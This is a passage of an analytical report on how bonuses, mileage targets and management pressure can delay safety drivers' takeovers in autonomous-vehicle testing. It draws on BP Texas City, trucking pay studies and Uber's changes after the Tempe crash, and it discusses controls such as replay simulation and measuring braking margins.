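The biggest difference is that safety drivers have far less time to decide. An aircraft at 500 feet descending at 1,000 feet per minute will reach the ground in 30 seconds, long enough for two pilots to exchange a few words. The water crews could take minutes and telephone a dispatcher. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds and no one to consult. The Chinese safety drivers said they couldn't think about company guidance in an emergency, so a written right to intervene would probably help only if it had already shaped their habits.

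Stop-work authority is more relevant to slower decisions in road testing, such as ending a shift because of fatigue or refusing to take out a car with a known braking fault. Ryan Kelley's complaint about hard braking in Pittsburgh and Robbie Miller's proposal to ground most of Uber's fleet called for decisions of this kind. In these cases, drivers and managers have time to hesitate out of concern for their jobs and reputations, as the gas workers did.

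A takeover is also much less disruptive than a go-around, since the software can be driving again within seconds. Like the water crews, a safety driver can finish the job another way, by driving the car. These differences may explain why Uber's drivers took over about once a mile while airline crews so rarely go around. A company also can't defend late takeovers by comparing them to unstable landings, because braking early in a car is usually far less risky than aborting a landing, except when braking hard with a vehicle close behind.

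Pilots share the danger with their passengers. If most of the 97% who do not go around are misjudging the risk, then even the prospect of dying in a crash is not enough to make people follow a rule they consider too strict. A safety driver has less to fear from a collision with a pedestrian. If the pilots are mostly right about the risk, we can learn little about safety drivers from their behaviour, because late takeovers cannot be justified in the same way.

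Because the rule defines an unstable approach in numbers, airlines can count the go-arounds that should have happened and didn't. A similar count would be useful in car testing. California's disengagement reports counted only the takeovers that did happen, so they didn't distinguish a driver who missed a hazard from one who never met one. A testing company could search its recordings for every moment when the car needed to brake at more than, say, 4 m/s² to avoid a collision, and check whether the software or the driver had acted by then. It would have to choose that threshold carefully, because drivers would probably disregard one they thought was unrealistic, much as pilots often disregard the 1,000-foot rule.

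## Pay tied to output and launch dates: BP, trucking and self-driving companies

A testing company can count every mile its cars drive, but it rarely knows how many hazards its drivers failed to react to. Economic theory predicts that if the company pays drivers by the mile, they will be less attentive to hazards. Most of the evidence comes from oil refining, manufacturing and trucking, where companies have used such incentives for much longer than self-driving developers have.

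### Two tasks, one of them easy to count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure their output and pay for it. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. For example, they cite critics of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, who expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

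The same argument applies to a safety driver who has to log miles and avoid hazards. The driver gives m units of attention to miles and h units to hazards, and the effort this takes depends only on the total, m + h. The company pays a bonus of a for each unit of attention to miles and b for each unit of attention to hazards, as far as it can measure them. If the driver moves one unit from hazards to miles, the effort stays the same but the bonus changes by:

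**a − b**

If a is larger than b, the driver gains from every such move and continues until h is zero. Miles are easy to measure, but to count avoided crashes the company would have to know what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. In practice b is therefore close to zero, and any bonus for miles draws the driver's attention away from the road.

With a fixed wage, a and b are both zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. A driver with no bonus might give 8 units of attention in total. The driver has no reason to prefer either task, so they might split the units as the company asks, with 3 for miles and 5 for hazards. A mileage bonus might raise the total to 10, but all of it would go to miles and none to hazards.

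This result is extreme because the example treats attention as perfectly interchangeable and leaves out the driver's own wish to avoid a crash. Real drivers would keep some attention on the road. But even in less extreme cases, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any task that competes with it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the others to a second, so that a bonus for the first can't distort the work of the second. Uber's two-person crews came fairly close to this, with one person at the laptop and the other at the wheel. When Uber merged the two jobs, the same person had to tag events, which a manager could easily check, and watch the road, which was much harder to check. Uber's pay for safety drivers was closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, since the drivers earned an hourly wage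 and their bonus criteria did not include miles.

The theory fits managers better than drivers in one respect. A driver gives up almost no miles by taking over, because a takeover lasts a few seconds and takes little effort. But a manager has a limited number of engineers, and if they spend a month on rare hazards, they have a month less to prepare a launch.

### What BP paid for at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), examines both the equipment failures and how BP paid its staff.

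The refinery's bonus scheme gave 50% of its weight to "cost leadership" and 10% to safety. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers each year, excluding deaths. Managers also had performance contracts that affected their pay and covered finances, plant reliability and safety. These contracts gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction, and typically less than 20% to health, safety and the environment. They counted deaths, but neither they nor the bonus scheme measured process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

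A manager who spent money on testing relief valves therefore scored worse on cost and no better on safety. In terms of the two-task model, b was zero for process safety, while a was large for a competing goal.

The injury rate misled managers because most recordable injuries come from everyday mishaps such as falls. A refinery can prevent many of those without making an explosion any less likely. Explosions are also too rare for annual figures to show whether the risk is rising. If a refinery's yearly chance of a disaster rose from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, it would still be more likely than not to go six years without one.

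In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate. But releases of hazardous material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, when three people also died in accidents at the site. BP increased the site's bonuses anyway. A vice president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but did not because the injury rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever".

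A change to the refinery's bonus formula gives a rough test of whether the bonus mattered. Until 2003, the formula included the share of process-safety action items (corrections arising from hazard reviews, audits and investigations) that staff completed. The completion rate was 95% in 2002 and 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process-safety manager said it had fallen since BP removed it from the formula. This is what the theory predicts, but it is a before-and-after comparison at a single site that was going through several reorganisations. The 95% may also overstate how much risk staff had dealt with, since consultants found that they tended to tick boxes and then forget about the risk.

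Cost-cutting would have been a problem even without bonuses, because BP required it. After its merger with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25%, and in late 2004 it asked for another 25% cut for 2005. Managers did have some freedom to resist. The head of one BP refinery considered the first cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, and the head of Texas City got part of the second one reversed.

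A few months before the explosion, the consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They heard many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after staff reported them because "the unit cannot come down now". These cases are the refinery's equivalent of suppressed interventions, as someone had noticed a hazard and someone else decided that stopping would cost too much. The consultants also found that managers were more willing to save money on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

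The Chemical Safety Board lists BP's habit of rewarding personal safety instead of process safety among the organisational causes of the disaster. This judgement concerns the company's priorities over several years and doesn't establish that anyone skipped a step during the restart to protect a bonus. BP said it disagreed with parts of the accident report but did not say which (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

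A test fleet's collision rate can mislead managers much as an injury rate can. Most of the crashes Uber's test cars had before the Tempe crash were rear-end collisions, so Uber could have halved its number of crashes without learning whether its software would account for a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

### Adding major hazards to the bonus

After the BP disasters, people who analysed them recommended including major-hazard safety in bonus calculations. Maslen and Hopkins's *Do incentives work?*, a qualitative study of managers' motivations in hazardous industries, examined how far companies had done this. Their book *Risky Rewards* draws partly on a study of bonus arrangements in eleven companies and discusses how such bonuses can backfire.

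A qualitative study like this is a good way to learn how managers understand their bonuses, but eleven companies are far too few to show whether bonuses change the number of major accidents. Managers may also be unwilling to admit that money affects their safety decisions, or may not realise that it does.

Rewarding the completion rate at Texas City probably led staff to close more items, but a manager could also close an item by doing the work poorly. A self-driving company that rewarded managers for closing reported software faults would have the same problem. Still, paying them to deal with hazards would be better than paying them only for miles.

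### Rewards for having no injuries

Some employers reward workers when few or no injuries occur. These bonuses resemble bonuses for few hard brakes or takeovers, because a lower count can mean either that the work has become safer or that people have changed what they report. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) reviewed the evidence for the US Congress.

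The GAO, which audits government programmes, distinguishes rewards for low injury rates from rewards for safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. It found 26 relevant studies published between 2001 and 2011. Six evaluated safety rewards. Only two of those examined whether the rewards affected injury reporting, and neither found an effect.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the two studies covered only rewards for safe behaviour, which give workers little reason to hide an injury. The only evidence that rewards for low injury rates are harmless is therefore the other study, a survey of nurses in two states about how often people in their workplace reported injuries. Those nurses may not have known about injuries that their colleagues kept quiet.

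Three other studies found that safety rewards reduced injuries, but they relied on recorded injury rates, which cannot show how much of the reduction came from under-reporting. Only one analysed rewards for safe behaviour separately from rewards for low injury rates. It found that the former reduced injuries and the latter had no effect.

The GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials from universities, unions, employers' associations and government agencies. Several thought that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting, especially when the injury is minor, the reward is large or a whole team loses it together. For example, an employer might pay $100 to each member of a 20-person team if nobody reports an injury all year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist in December would cost the team $2,000, including their own $100, and everyone would know who had reported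 it.

These are opinions, and some of the people interviewed represented groups with a stake in the issue. Better data is hard to get because researchers usually can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify people who didn't report their injuries. But a study of a large retail chain found evidence of under-reporting from a related policy, drug testing after accidents. The tests seemed to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

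The GAO estimated from a survey of manufacturing sites that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded low injury rates in 2010, compared with 14% that rewarded safe behaviour. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% rewarded low injury rates if customers had asked to see their rates before signing, and 13% did if customers had not. The samples were small, and larger firms may be more likely both to offer rewards and to face such questions. Still, outside attention to a number could plausibly lead managers to reward improvements in it, and publishing takeover rates raises the same concern.

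A reward for few interventions could be more dangerous than a reward for few injuries, even if it distorted the figures less. A worker who hides an injury has already been hurt, and the main harm in hiding it is that the employer doesn't learn about the hazard. A safety driver usually can't hide a takeover or a hard brake, because the car records it, so the only way to keep the count down is to not intervene.

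### Paying truckers by the mile

Nearly all long-distance truckload drivers in the US earn a piece rate, a set amount per mile or per load regardless of how long the work takes. This makes them the large group most comparable to safety drivers who earn a mileage bonus.

Pay by the mile gives a trucker almost no reason to avoid braking. At 29.5 cents a mile, the average in one survey from the late 1990s, a driver going 60 mph who loses 20 seconds to a hazard earns about 10 cents less. The incentive to drive fast or for too many hours is much stronger, since an extra hour at that speed earns nearly $18. If piece rates cause crashes, they probably do so through speed and fatigue.

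Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002), in *Paying for Safety*, looked for a link between pay and crashes in three sets of data:

| Data | Estimated effect of 10% more pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 trucking companies in 1998 | 9.2% fewer crashes, counting benefits as pay | Companies chose whether to take part, and the data lacked drivers' experience |
| 11,540 drivers at the trucking company J.B. Hunt, before and after a large pay rise | 34% lower crash risk for a higher starting rate; 6% lower for a rise during employment | The company also changed whom it hired and kept |
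| A survey of drivers at truck stops in five Midwestern states | 21% lower crash risk | Drivers reported their own crashes, and the model as a whole was not statistically significant |

The J.B. Hunt study is the most informative because it followed drivers month by month, with data from 13 months before the pay rise and 13 months after, between September 1995 and March 1998. The average starting rate rose from 26.2 to 33.6 cents a mile, and drivers who received a rise got 38% more on average. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review for the US government, reports that the rise was associated with about 50% fewer crashes.

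But before the pay rise, J.B. Hunt typically hired people with no experience and trained them on the job. Afterwards it used the higher pay to attract experienced drivers and screened applicants carefully. It also said it would keep only its safest existing drivers. Truckers have the most crashes in their first year, so these changes would have reduced crashes even if the money didn't change how anyone drove. Belzer and colleagues did not know how much experience the existing drivers had, and acknowledge that the drivers who got a rise tended to be safer anyway.

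They argue that for public policy it may not matter whether higher pay attracts safer drivers or makes drivers safer, because the roads are safer either way. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company raised its pay, they would compete for the same experienced drivers, and part of one company's gain would be another's loss. The difference also matters for safety drivers, because evidence that higher wages attract better applicants doesn't show whether a mileage bonus would make a particular driver slower to brake.

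Belzer and colleagues' explanation based on working hours also has a problem. They estimate that truckers work more as pay rises to 31.4 cents a mile, where they average 65.1 hours a week, and less above that rate, averaging 50.6 hours at 42.1 cents. They conclude that higher pay reduces hours, but their estimates support this only above 31.4 cents. By the same estimates, J.B. Hunt's raise from 26.2 to 33.6 cents would have added two or three hours a week. The company's drivers covered almost the same monthly distance before and after the raise (9,155 and 9,190 miles), so reduced fatigue from shorter hours probably doesn't explain the drop in crashes.

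More recent studies also link better pay to fewer crashes. Faulkiner and Belzer (2019), in *Returns to compensation in trucking*, compared two groups of drivers hired by a large trucking company under different pay systems. Higher wages for experienced drivers led more of them to stay, and these drivers had lower crash costs. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* found that companies in counties where truckers earn relatively well tend to have fewer crashes. Both results could come from who takes the job and stays in it.

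### Pay per mile or pay per hour

All of these studies compare different levels of trucker pay. Researchers need to compare piece rates with hourly pay to learn whether paying for output is dangerous, but hardly any long-distance truckload companies pay by the hour.

One study in the National Academies' review used the same truck-stop survey as Belzer and colleagues and found that hourly drivers were about 10% less likely to have had a crash than drivers paid by the mile. The two groups may have been doing different work. For example, a driver who makes regular runs between the same depots knows the route and probably sleeps at home more often.

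In *Truck Driver Compensation and Crash Risk*, Guo and Xiang (2024) matched each driver who had crashed with up to five who hadn't and compared how their employers paid them. They found differences large enough that the National Academies thought a better study might be worthwhile. However, the original researchers had matched drivers only on years of experience and on being at work when the crash happened. Many drivers did not respond, and the survey's questions about pay were poorly designed.

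The National Academies concluded that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether the way companies pay truckers affects safety. That is a fair reading of the studies, but the effect could still be large. When almost all truckers work under the same pay system, even a large effect would be hard to detect.

The review includes better evidence that time pressure changes how people drive. In a 2010 survey, 15% of long-distance truckers said they often received unrealistic delivery schedules, and those who did were 7.5 times as likely as other drivers to say they often exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph. That ratio is too large to dismiss easily, although the drivers reported both the schedules and the speeding themselves, and someone who speeds has a motive to blame the schedule.

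Electronic logging produced an effect much like the one Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. In late 2017, US regulators began enforcing a rule requiring truckers to record their hours with a device that is hard to falsify. The share of inspections that found a violation of the limits on working hours fell from 1.17% to 0.77%, but speeding violations increased. Pay still depended on miles and customers still wanted their deliveries on time, so some drivers apparently made up the lost time by driving faster.

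A self-driving company could cause a similar shift if it monitored its safety drivers for phone use while pressing them to drive more miles. The drivers might put their phones away but skip their breaks.

### Google's payments for the project's value

Google's self-driving project had an unusual pay plan, mainly for people who built the cars. IBTimes UK's *'F-you money'*, which summarises a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the plan, dates its start to 2010. The plan linked pay to the project's performance instead of Google's advertising revenue. Some employees received bonuses and equity in the project, and Google later multiplied these amounts and paid them out. One employee had a multiplier of 16 applied to four years of accumulated awards, which would turn $200,000 into $3.2 million.

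IBTimes UK doesn't mention a safety condition, takeovers, miles or a launch date in its account of the plan, so any effect on safety would have come through the project's value. A fatal crash would probably have made the project less valuable, so employees with a stake in it had a financial reason to prevent one. But an employee could lose no more than the stake and could gain millions, and this kind of payoff tends to make risks more attractive.

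The plan's effect would have depended largely on what the people valuing the project could see. A long run without a takeover, such as those in the founders' 1,000-mile challenge, is more impressive and easier to understand than a fault that engineers found and removed before it hurt anyone. If visible progress raised the valuation and hidden risk did not lower it, the plan would have rewarded the easily measured task, as a mileage bonus does.

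The timing of the payments was another weakness. Google applied a second multiplier in late 2015, before its cars carried paying passengers, and some employees received several million dollars. Several veterans then felt rich enough to leave, and some founded their own companies. Anyone whose work contained a design fault would have been paid before a large public service could reveal it. Texas City's managers also expected some consequences of their decisions to appear after they had left their posts.

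The division adopted a more conventional pay structure when it became Waymo in December 2016. The reported complaints about the old plan were about its cost and the loss of staff. Nobody quoted in the account says the plan made the cars less safe or discouraged anyone from intervening.

### A bonus for launching on time

A bonus that depends on a launch date gives a manager a stronger incentive to avoid delay than a stake in the project's value does, because a short delay can cost the manager the whole bonus. Suppose a manager will receive $500,000 if a driverless service opens by the end of December. In November, testers find a fault that will take two months to fix. The manager thinks the fault has a 5% chance of causing a serious crash in the first year, and that such a crash would cost them $2 million in lost earnings and reputation.

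Launching anyway has an expected cost to the manager of $100,000 (5% of $2 million), much less than the bonus. The manager would be better off financially by waiting only if the chance of a crash were above 25%. If the testers had found the same fault in June, fixing it would have cost the manager nothing. Pressure to dismiss a safety problem is therefore strongest just before the launch, when the company is also doing its final tests.

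Adding a safety condition to the bonus may not change this much. If the company takes back the bonus after a serious crash, the threshold falls only from 25% to 20%, because the manager is still likely to keep the money. If the company moves the deadline whenever testers find a serious fault, the manager gets the bonus either way and has no financial reason to launch early. The remaining difficulty is deciding which faults are serious, and someone other than the manager should do that. If a safety score determines 10% of a launch bonus, the weight safety had at Texas City, a manager could do badly on safety and still receive most of the money.

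These numbers are invented, and many managers would delay a launch they believed had a 5% chance of seriously hurting someone, even if they lost their bonus. A more realistic danger is that the bonus affects their estimate of the risk. A manager who wants to launch may accept weak evidence that the chance is only 1%.

### What would link a pay plan to fewer interventions

The terms of a pay plan are the easiest part to find out. Public companies describe their top executives' pay in filings, but the filings usually don't cover the engineers who set braking thresholds or the contractors who employ safety drivers. For each group, an investigator would need to know what the bonus was based on, how much of their pay depended on it and whether a needless takeover or a delay for safety reasons could reduce the bonus.

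The pay terms alone can't show that anyone acted on them. The best evidence would be a dated decision, such as a higher threshold for hard braking or an instruction to wait before taking over, along with messages discussing the target. Late takeovers wouldn't be enough either, because they can have other causes. Tesla's test drivers said they had learned to wait so that engineers could collect data, and no published account attributes this to a bonus.

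The investigator would then have to show that interventions came later or less often in comparable situations. Crash counts are a poor way to do this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in crash rates between two groups of drivers, a study would need roughly 950 crashes across both groups. Uber's test cars averaged about one crash per 65,000 miles before the Tempe crash. At that rate, the study would need around 62 million miles of testing, more than six times what all the companies testing in California drove in the latest reporting year.

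Recordings would give an answer much sooner than crash counts, because drivers meet doubtful situations far more often than they crash. The National Academies could not imagine a feasible and ethical experiment that randomly assigned truckers to different kinds of pay. A self-driving company that already pays a mileage bonus could run a safer experiment by ending it at randomly chosen depots a few months before the others. Reviewers who didn't know which depot a recording came from could measure how long each driver took to react to a visible hazard. All the depots would need to run the same software during the trial, since drivers also take over less often when the car gets better.

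## Controls that protect the decision to intervene

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. When it started again, on 20 December 2018, it had changed the software, the crews and the organisation. The NTSB describes the changes in enough detail to match most of them to a pressure they could counter:

| | Before the crash | From December 2018 | Pressure it could counter |
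|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay, jerk limit of 5 m/s³, no hard braking just to soften an impact | No delay, jerk limit of 20 m/s³, hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable | Avoiding false alarms |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On | None (Uber had switched it off for technical reasons) |
| Crew | One person | Two people | Running more cars with the same staff |
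| Attention checks | Managers rarely reviewed video | A camera system sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, and notifies a supervisor | Monotony and phones |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 hours at most | Up to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 | Mileage goals |
| Raising concerns | Drivers could report rule-breaking | Any employee could report a concern and request a halt to testing | Fear of seeming disloyal |
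| Safety management | The head of operations doubled as safety manager | A separate safety department | Deadlines |

Uber first cut the braking delay to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed the delay altogether. Uber told the NTSB that these changes did not make the car brake hard for false alarms more often.

This is the best evidence that Uber could do without the delay, but it comes from easy driving. Uber was testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. With the new jerk limit and braking at up to 7 m/s², a car stops in about 11 metres from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to determine whether a hazard is real from about three times as far away, where its sensors provide less information. On a short loop, engineers can also learn every bush and signpost that triggers the brakes.

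Uber had also improved the software's tracking and prediction by then, so the result doesn't show that the March 2018 software could have worked without the delay, even at 25 mph.

The loop also couldn't show whether the new programme prevented crashes. At Uber's earlier average of roughly one crash per 65,000 miles, a car would crash about once in 65,000 laps.

### Keeping the driver able to act

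The camera system could have helped prevent the crash in Tempe. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact, and the last chance to avoid the crash by braking hard came a little over a second before it. A chime after she had looked down for three seconds would have given her nearly two seconds to look up and brake, but a chime after five seconds would have come too late.

A camera can track where a driver is looking but can't detect whether the driver has noticed a pedestrian. Drivers may also learn how long they can look away before the chime sounds. Uber said it used the system for coaching, which should make drivers resent it less, but the same recordings could also be used to justify firing them. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends using mature monitoring technology so that a company isn't testing the camera and the car at the same time. The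 group adds that monitoring may become more important as the software improves, because drivers' attention is more likely to wander when failures are rare (AVSC, 2019).

AVSC also recommends two-person crews, but only for early-stage testing, and a company that wants more cars on the road can decide that its software is past that stage. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance has a similar exception. Above 25 mph, a company needs either a second person in the front or enhanced training for a lone driver. According to the NTSB, all six developers testing in the state in late 2019 used two people, including Uber, which was exempt because it tested at low speed.

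The case for a second person in the car rests on judgement rather than a comparison of crash rates. The NTSB's argument is plausible, but two people can also distract each other. AVSC recommends limiting conversation to the safe operation of the car, though few crews could probably do that for a whole shift.

Limits on driving time are easy to check from the car's logs. They would not have helped in Tempe, where the driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Uber had rules on breaks before the crash, but Ryan Kelley still felt that managers wanted him to skip his breaks. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving and says drivers should "feel empowered" to take more. A manager who needs the miles can discourage those extra breaks without violating any written rule.

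### Taking over early and replaying the event

Drivers at Tesla and at some Chinese companies said they were told to wait so that engineers could see what the software would do. A company can avoid much of this conflict by telling drivers to take over as soon as they have doubts, then using a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. This usually involves six steps:

1. The car records its sensor data, the software's decisions and the moment the driver took over.
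2. Engineers run the same version of the software on the recording up to the takeover, and check that it makes the same decisions as it did on the road.
3. At the moment of the takeover, they remove the driver's braking and steering and let the software control a simulated car.
4. The simulated car soon reaches places where the real one never was, so the engineers have to generate what its sensors would have detected there and decide how everyone else on the road would have moved.
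5. They repeat the run with different assumptions, recording any collisions, the speed of impact and the smallest gap.
6. If the software would have done something dangerous, they log a fault and use the scene to test later versions.

The first step needs good records. The UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023) recommends recording the time of any intervention and, at least ten times a second, whether the car was in automated mode, its speed, its braking and steering commands, and nearby road users.

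Replay makes waiting less valuable. In the Tesla example, with a recording worth 9 units, the driver would take over only if at least 50% sure that the car would not recover. That threshold falls to 14% if replay preserves four-fifths of the recording's value, and to 5% if it preserves all of it.

Drivers also wait to intervene because they want to learn what the car can handle, which AVSC's training recommendations address. AVSC recommends that drivers practise with deliberate faults on a closed course, never on public roads, and that companies brief the crew at least daily on software changes and known limitations. The Chinese drivers, who mostly learned by trial and error, could have benefited from both. A briefing becomes a formality if someone reads out the same list every morning, and even a good one can't cover undiscovered faults.

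Early takeovers interrupt the test, and an abrupt one can cause a crash, as when an Uber driver avoided an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Replaying takeovers also takes engineers' time, so a company with thousands a month would probably have to replay only a sample, ideally a random one so that nobody could leave out the embarrassing cases.

### What the other road users would have done

The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph and a pedestrian is walking towards its lane from the side. The driver takes over when the car is 40 metres from the point where their paths cross and the pedestrian is 3 metres from the 2-metre-wide strip of road that the car will occupy. In the replay, the software doesn't slow down, so the car reaches that point after 3 seconds.

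| Assumption about the pedestrian | When the pedestrian is in the car's way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the kerb | Never | No collision |
| Keeps walking at 1.4 m/s | From 2.1 to 3.6 seconds | Hit at 30 mph |
| Hurries across at 2 m/s | From 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | Missed by about a metre |

The software behaves identically in all three cases. The recording can't show which assumption is right, because the real pedestrian was reacting to a car that had started to brake. Someone who sees a car slow down may keep walking, but might have stopped if the car hadn't slowed. Replaying the pedestrian's recorded movements could therefore show the software causing a collision that would never have happened. It could also miss a collision that would have happened, for example if the pedestrian stepped back because the real car braked sharply.

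A company can lower its fault count by assuming that pedestrians are alert and usually stop. It can also count only collisions, which excludes a pedestrian missed by a metre at 30 mph. A sensible test would set a minimum gap that depends on speed and report the results under several assumptions. The people whose software is being tested shouldn't choose those assumptions.

Every version of Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had Elaine Herzberg walking in a straight line at a constant speed, and the car avoided her only because she kept walking. If she had stopped instead, the car might have hit her more often.

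Uber's own simulation depends less on the pedestrian's behaviour, because the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car could have stopped whether she walked on or stood still. Replay is more reliable when the software reacts early than in close calls, where engineers most want an answer.

Simulated sensors can also be unrealistically accurate, as Volvo's were. A replay of the Tempe crash that identified the pedestrian for Uber's software would have missed the main fault, which was that the software kept changing its classification of her.

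California's new rules prevent companies from using replay to avoid reporting a system failure. But replay can still put pressure on drivers if managers treat every takeover that turns out to be unneeded as a mistake. If a driver should act on a 5% chance that the car won't recover, 19 out of 20 takeovers at that threshold will be unneeded. If replay shows that almost every takeover in a fleet was necessary, the drivers are probably waiting too long.

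### Takeovers in pay and appraisal

Companies can forbid managers from using takeover counts in pay or appraisal. This removes the direct penalty for an unnecessary takeover, but supervisors can still criticize the driver for it. Tesla's test drivers said supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, and that some of them feared for their jobs as a result. A ban therefore also has to cover informal criticism, which is much harder to enforce.

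The ban also has a drawback, because the count is useful. A driver who takes over at every junction may need more training, and one who never takes over may not be paying attention. In its code, the UK government recommends that companies consider how to measure safety drivers' performance. As a compromise, companies could show individual counts to trainers but not to the managers who decide pay, though in a small team those managers will probably learn the counts anyway.

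Some employers go further and reward interventions. Under Vietnam Airlines' *Summary of consequences of safety behaviour*, employees who recognise a danger that the safety management system missed, and intervene, can receive praise, special awards, good appraisals or promotion. Managers whose staff do this regularly can also receive recognition. The summary is a table of the airline's policy and doesn't give results.

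The effect of rewarding safety drivers for taking over would depend on which takeovers the company rewarded. Under the distorted incentives in the first section, a driver takes over only if a hazard is at least 9% likely to be real. A reward worth 100 units for catching a real hazard would lower this threshold to about 5%. But if the company rewarded every takeover, even unneeded ones, with more than the 10 units a driver loses for a false alarm, the driver would gain by taking over constantly. Rewarding only takeovers for real hazards would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which hazards were real, and a manager who shares in the credit has a reason to count doubtful ones.

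The usual proposal for managers and engineers is to make their bonuses depend on safety. A condition such as "no serious crashes" is weak because a team can usually meet it by luck. A company could instead withhold the bonus if reviewers found that drivers had started braking later, or that a team had loosened its braking rules without a safety assessment. Managers can directly influence when drivers brake and how the rules change, so this condition is more likely to affect what they do. However, they could argue endlessly about whether the hazards in two periods were comparable. There is little evidence that such conditions work, and the drop in process-safety work at Texas City after BP changed the bonus formula is only one case.

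### Reporting without blame

Under a no-blame rule for takeovers, the company promises not to penalize drivers for takeovers that prove unnecessary. Airlines have similar policies for go-arounds, but there is no good evidence on whether they change what pilots do. The rule is easy to adopt and removes an excuse for waiting. It will probably matter most to new drivers, who haven't yet seen how their managers react.

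A wider promise also protects drivers who report mistakes and concerns. AVSC recommends training drivers to document safety concerns and encouraging them to share these openly. Drivers will judge the promise by what happens to the first people who rely on it. Before the crash, Uber encouraged drivers to report their own violations, but Adam Caplinger lost his job after reporting that he had taken a photo at a red light. Using a phone in a test car is dangerous enough to justify dismissal, but if self-reporting doesn't reduce the penalty, drivers will report only what they expect the company to discover anyway.

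Drivers also have to know about the promise. A month before the Tempe crash, Uber sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined. The NTSB found that this memo was the company's only communication with drivers about fatigue.

Uber's later "concern reporting" system allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. This is weaker than stop-work authority because someone else decides whether to grant the request. The NTSB doesn't say who made that decision or how often employees asked. Robbie Miller had effectively made such a request five days before the crash. A formal system might have obliged Uber to answer him sooner, but Uber could still have decided wrongly.

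The number of reports is a poor measure of whether the system works. A rise could mean that the cars have got worse or that people have become more willing to speak, and a target for reports will produce trivial ones. Reports can also become uninformative. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 and found distinct descriptions in only 4% of them. On average, drivers had started 86% of the disengagements, sometimes purely out of caution, but an engineer can't learn from stock phrases what worried them. Those reports went to a regulator, so companies had little reason to be frank. Internal reports could become just as uninformative if nobody acts on them.

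### Measuring how late drivers act

Counting takeovers can't show whether drivers are waiting longer, but recordings can. For a stationary hazard in the car's lane, the time that a driver still had in hand when the brakes came on is:

**margin = (distance to the hazard − stopping distance) / speed**

At 30 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 11 metres. A driver who brakes 30 metres from the hazard could have waited another 1.4 seconds and still stopped in time, while one who brakes at 20 metres had a margin of only 0.7 seconds. Both avoid the crash. If the typical margin falls from 1.4 to 0.7 seconds after a manager sets a new target, the company has a warning that it might not get from its crash figures for years.

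The car in Tempe entered the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within the first 1.9 seconds. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the roughly two seconds the car would take to stop, but a braking car covers only half as much ground in that time as one at constant speed. The car was about 74 metres away and needed about 21 to stop, so the driver had 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds, to start braking. Even allowing for a short brake lag, this is longer than the NTSB calculated, which strengthens its conclusion that an attentive driver had time to react.

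Measuring margins only at takeovers would leave out the worst cases, in which nobody acted. The company also has to search its recordings for hazards that passed without a reaction, including near misses where the other person got out of the way. Reviewers must judge which hazards are comparable and when each one became visible. A team can improve its figures by choosing a later time or a narrower definition of a near miss. It helps to keep the definitions fixed and not tell reviewers which depot or period a recording comes from.

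British guidance has moved in this direction. ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025) reports that a draft revision of a British standard for trials changed how companies should prioritise responses to incidents and near misses.

### Who decides that the car is ready

Before the crash, one person at Uber was responsible both for keeping the cars on the road and for deciding whether they should be there. The new safety department took over operational safety and driver training, and Uber separated the teams doing this work from development and testing. Uber also hired a head of operational safety from aviation.

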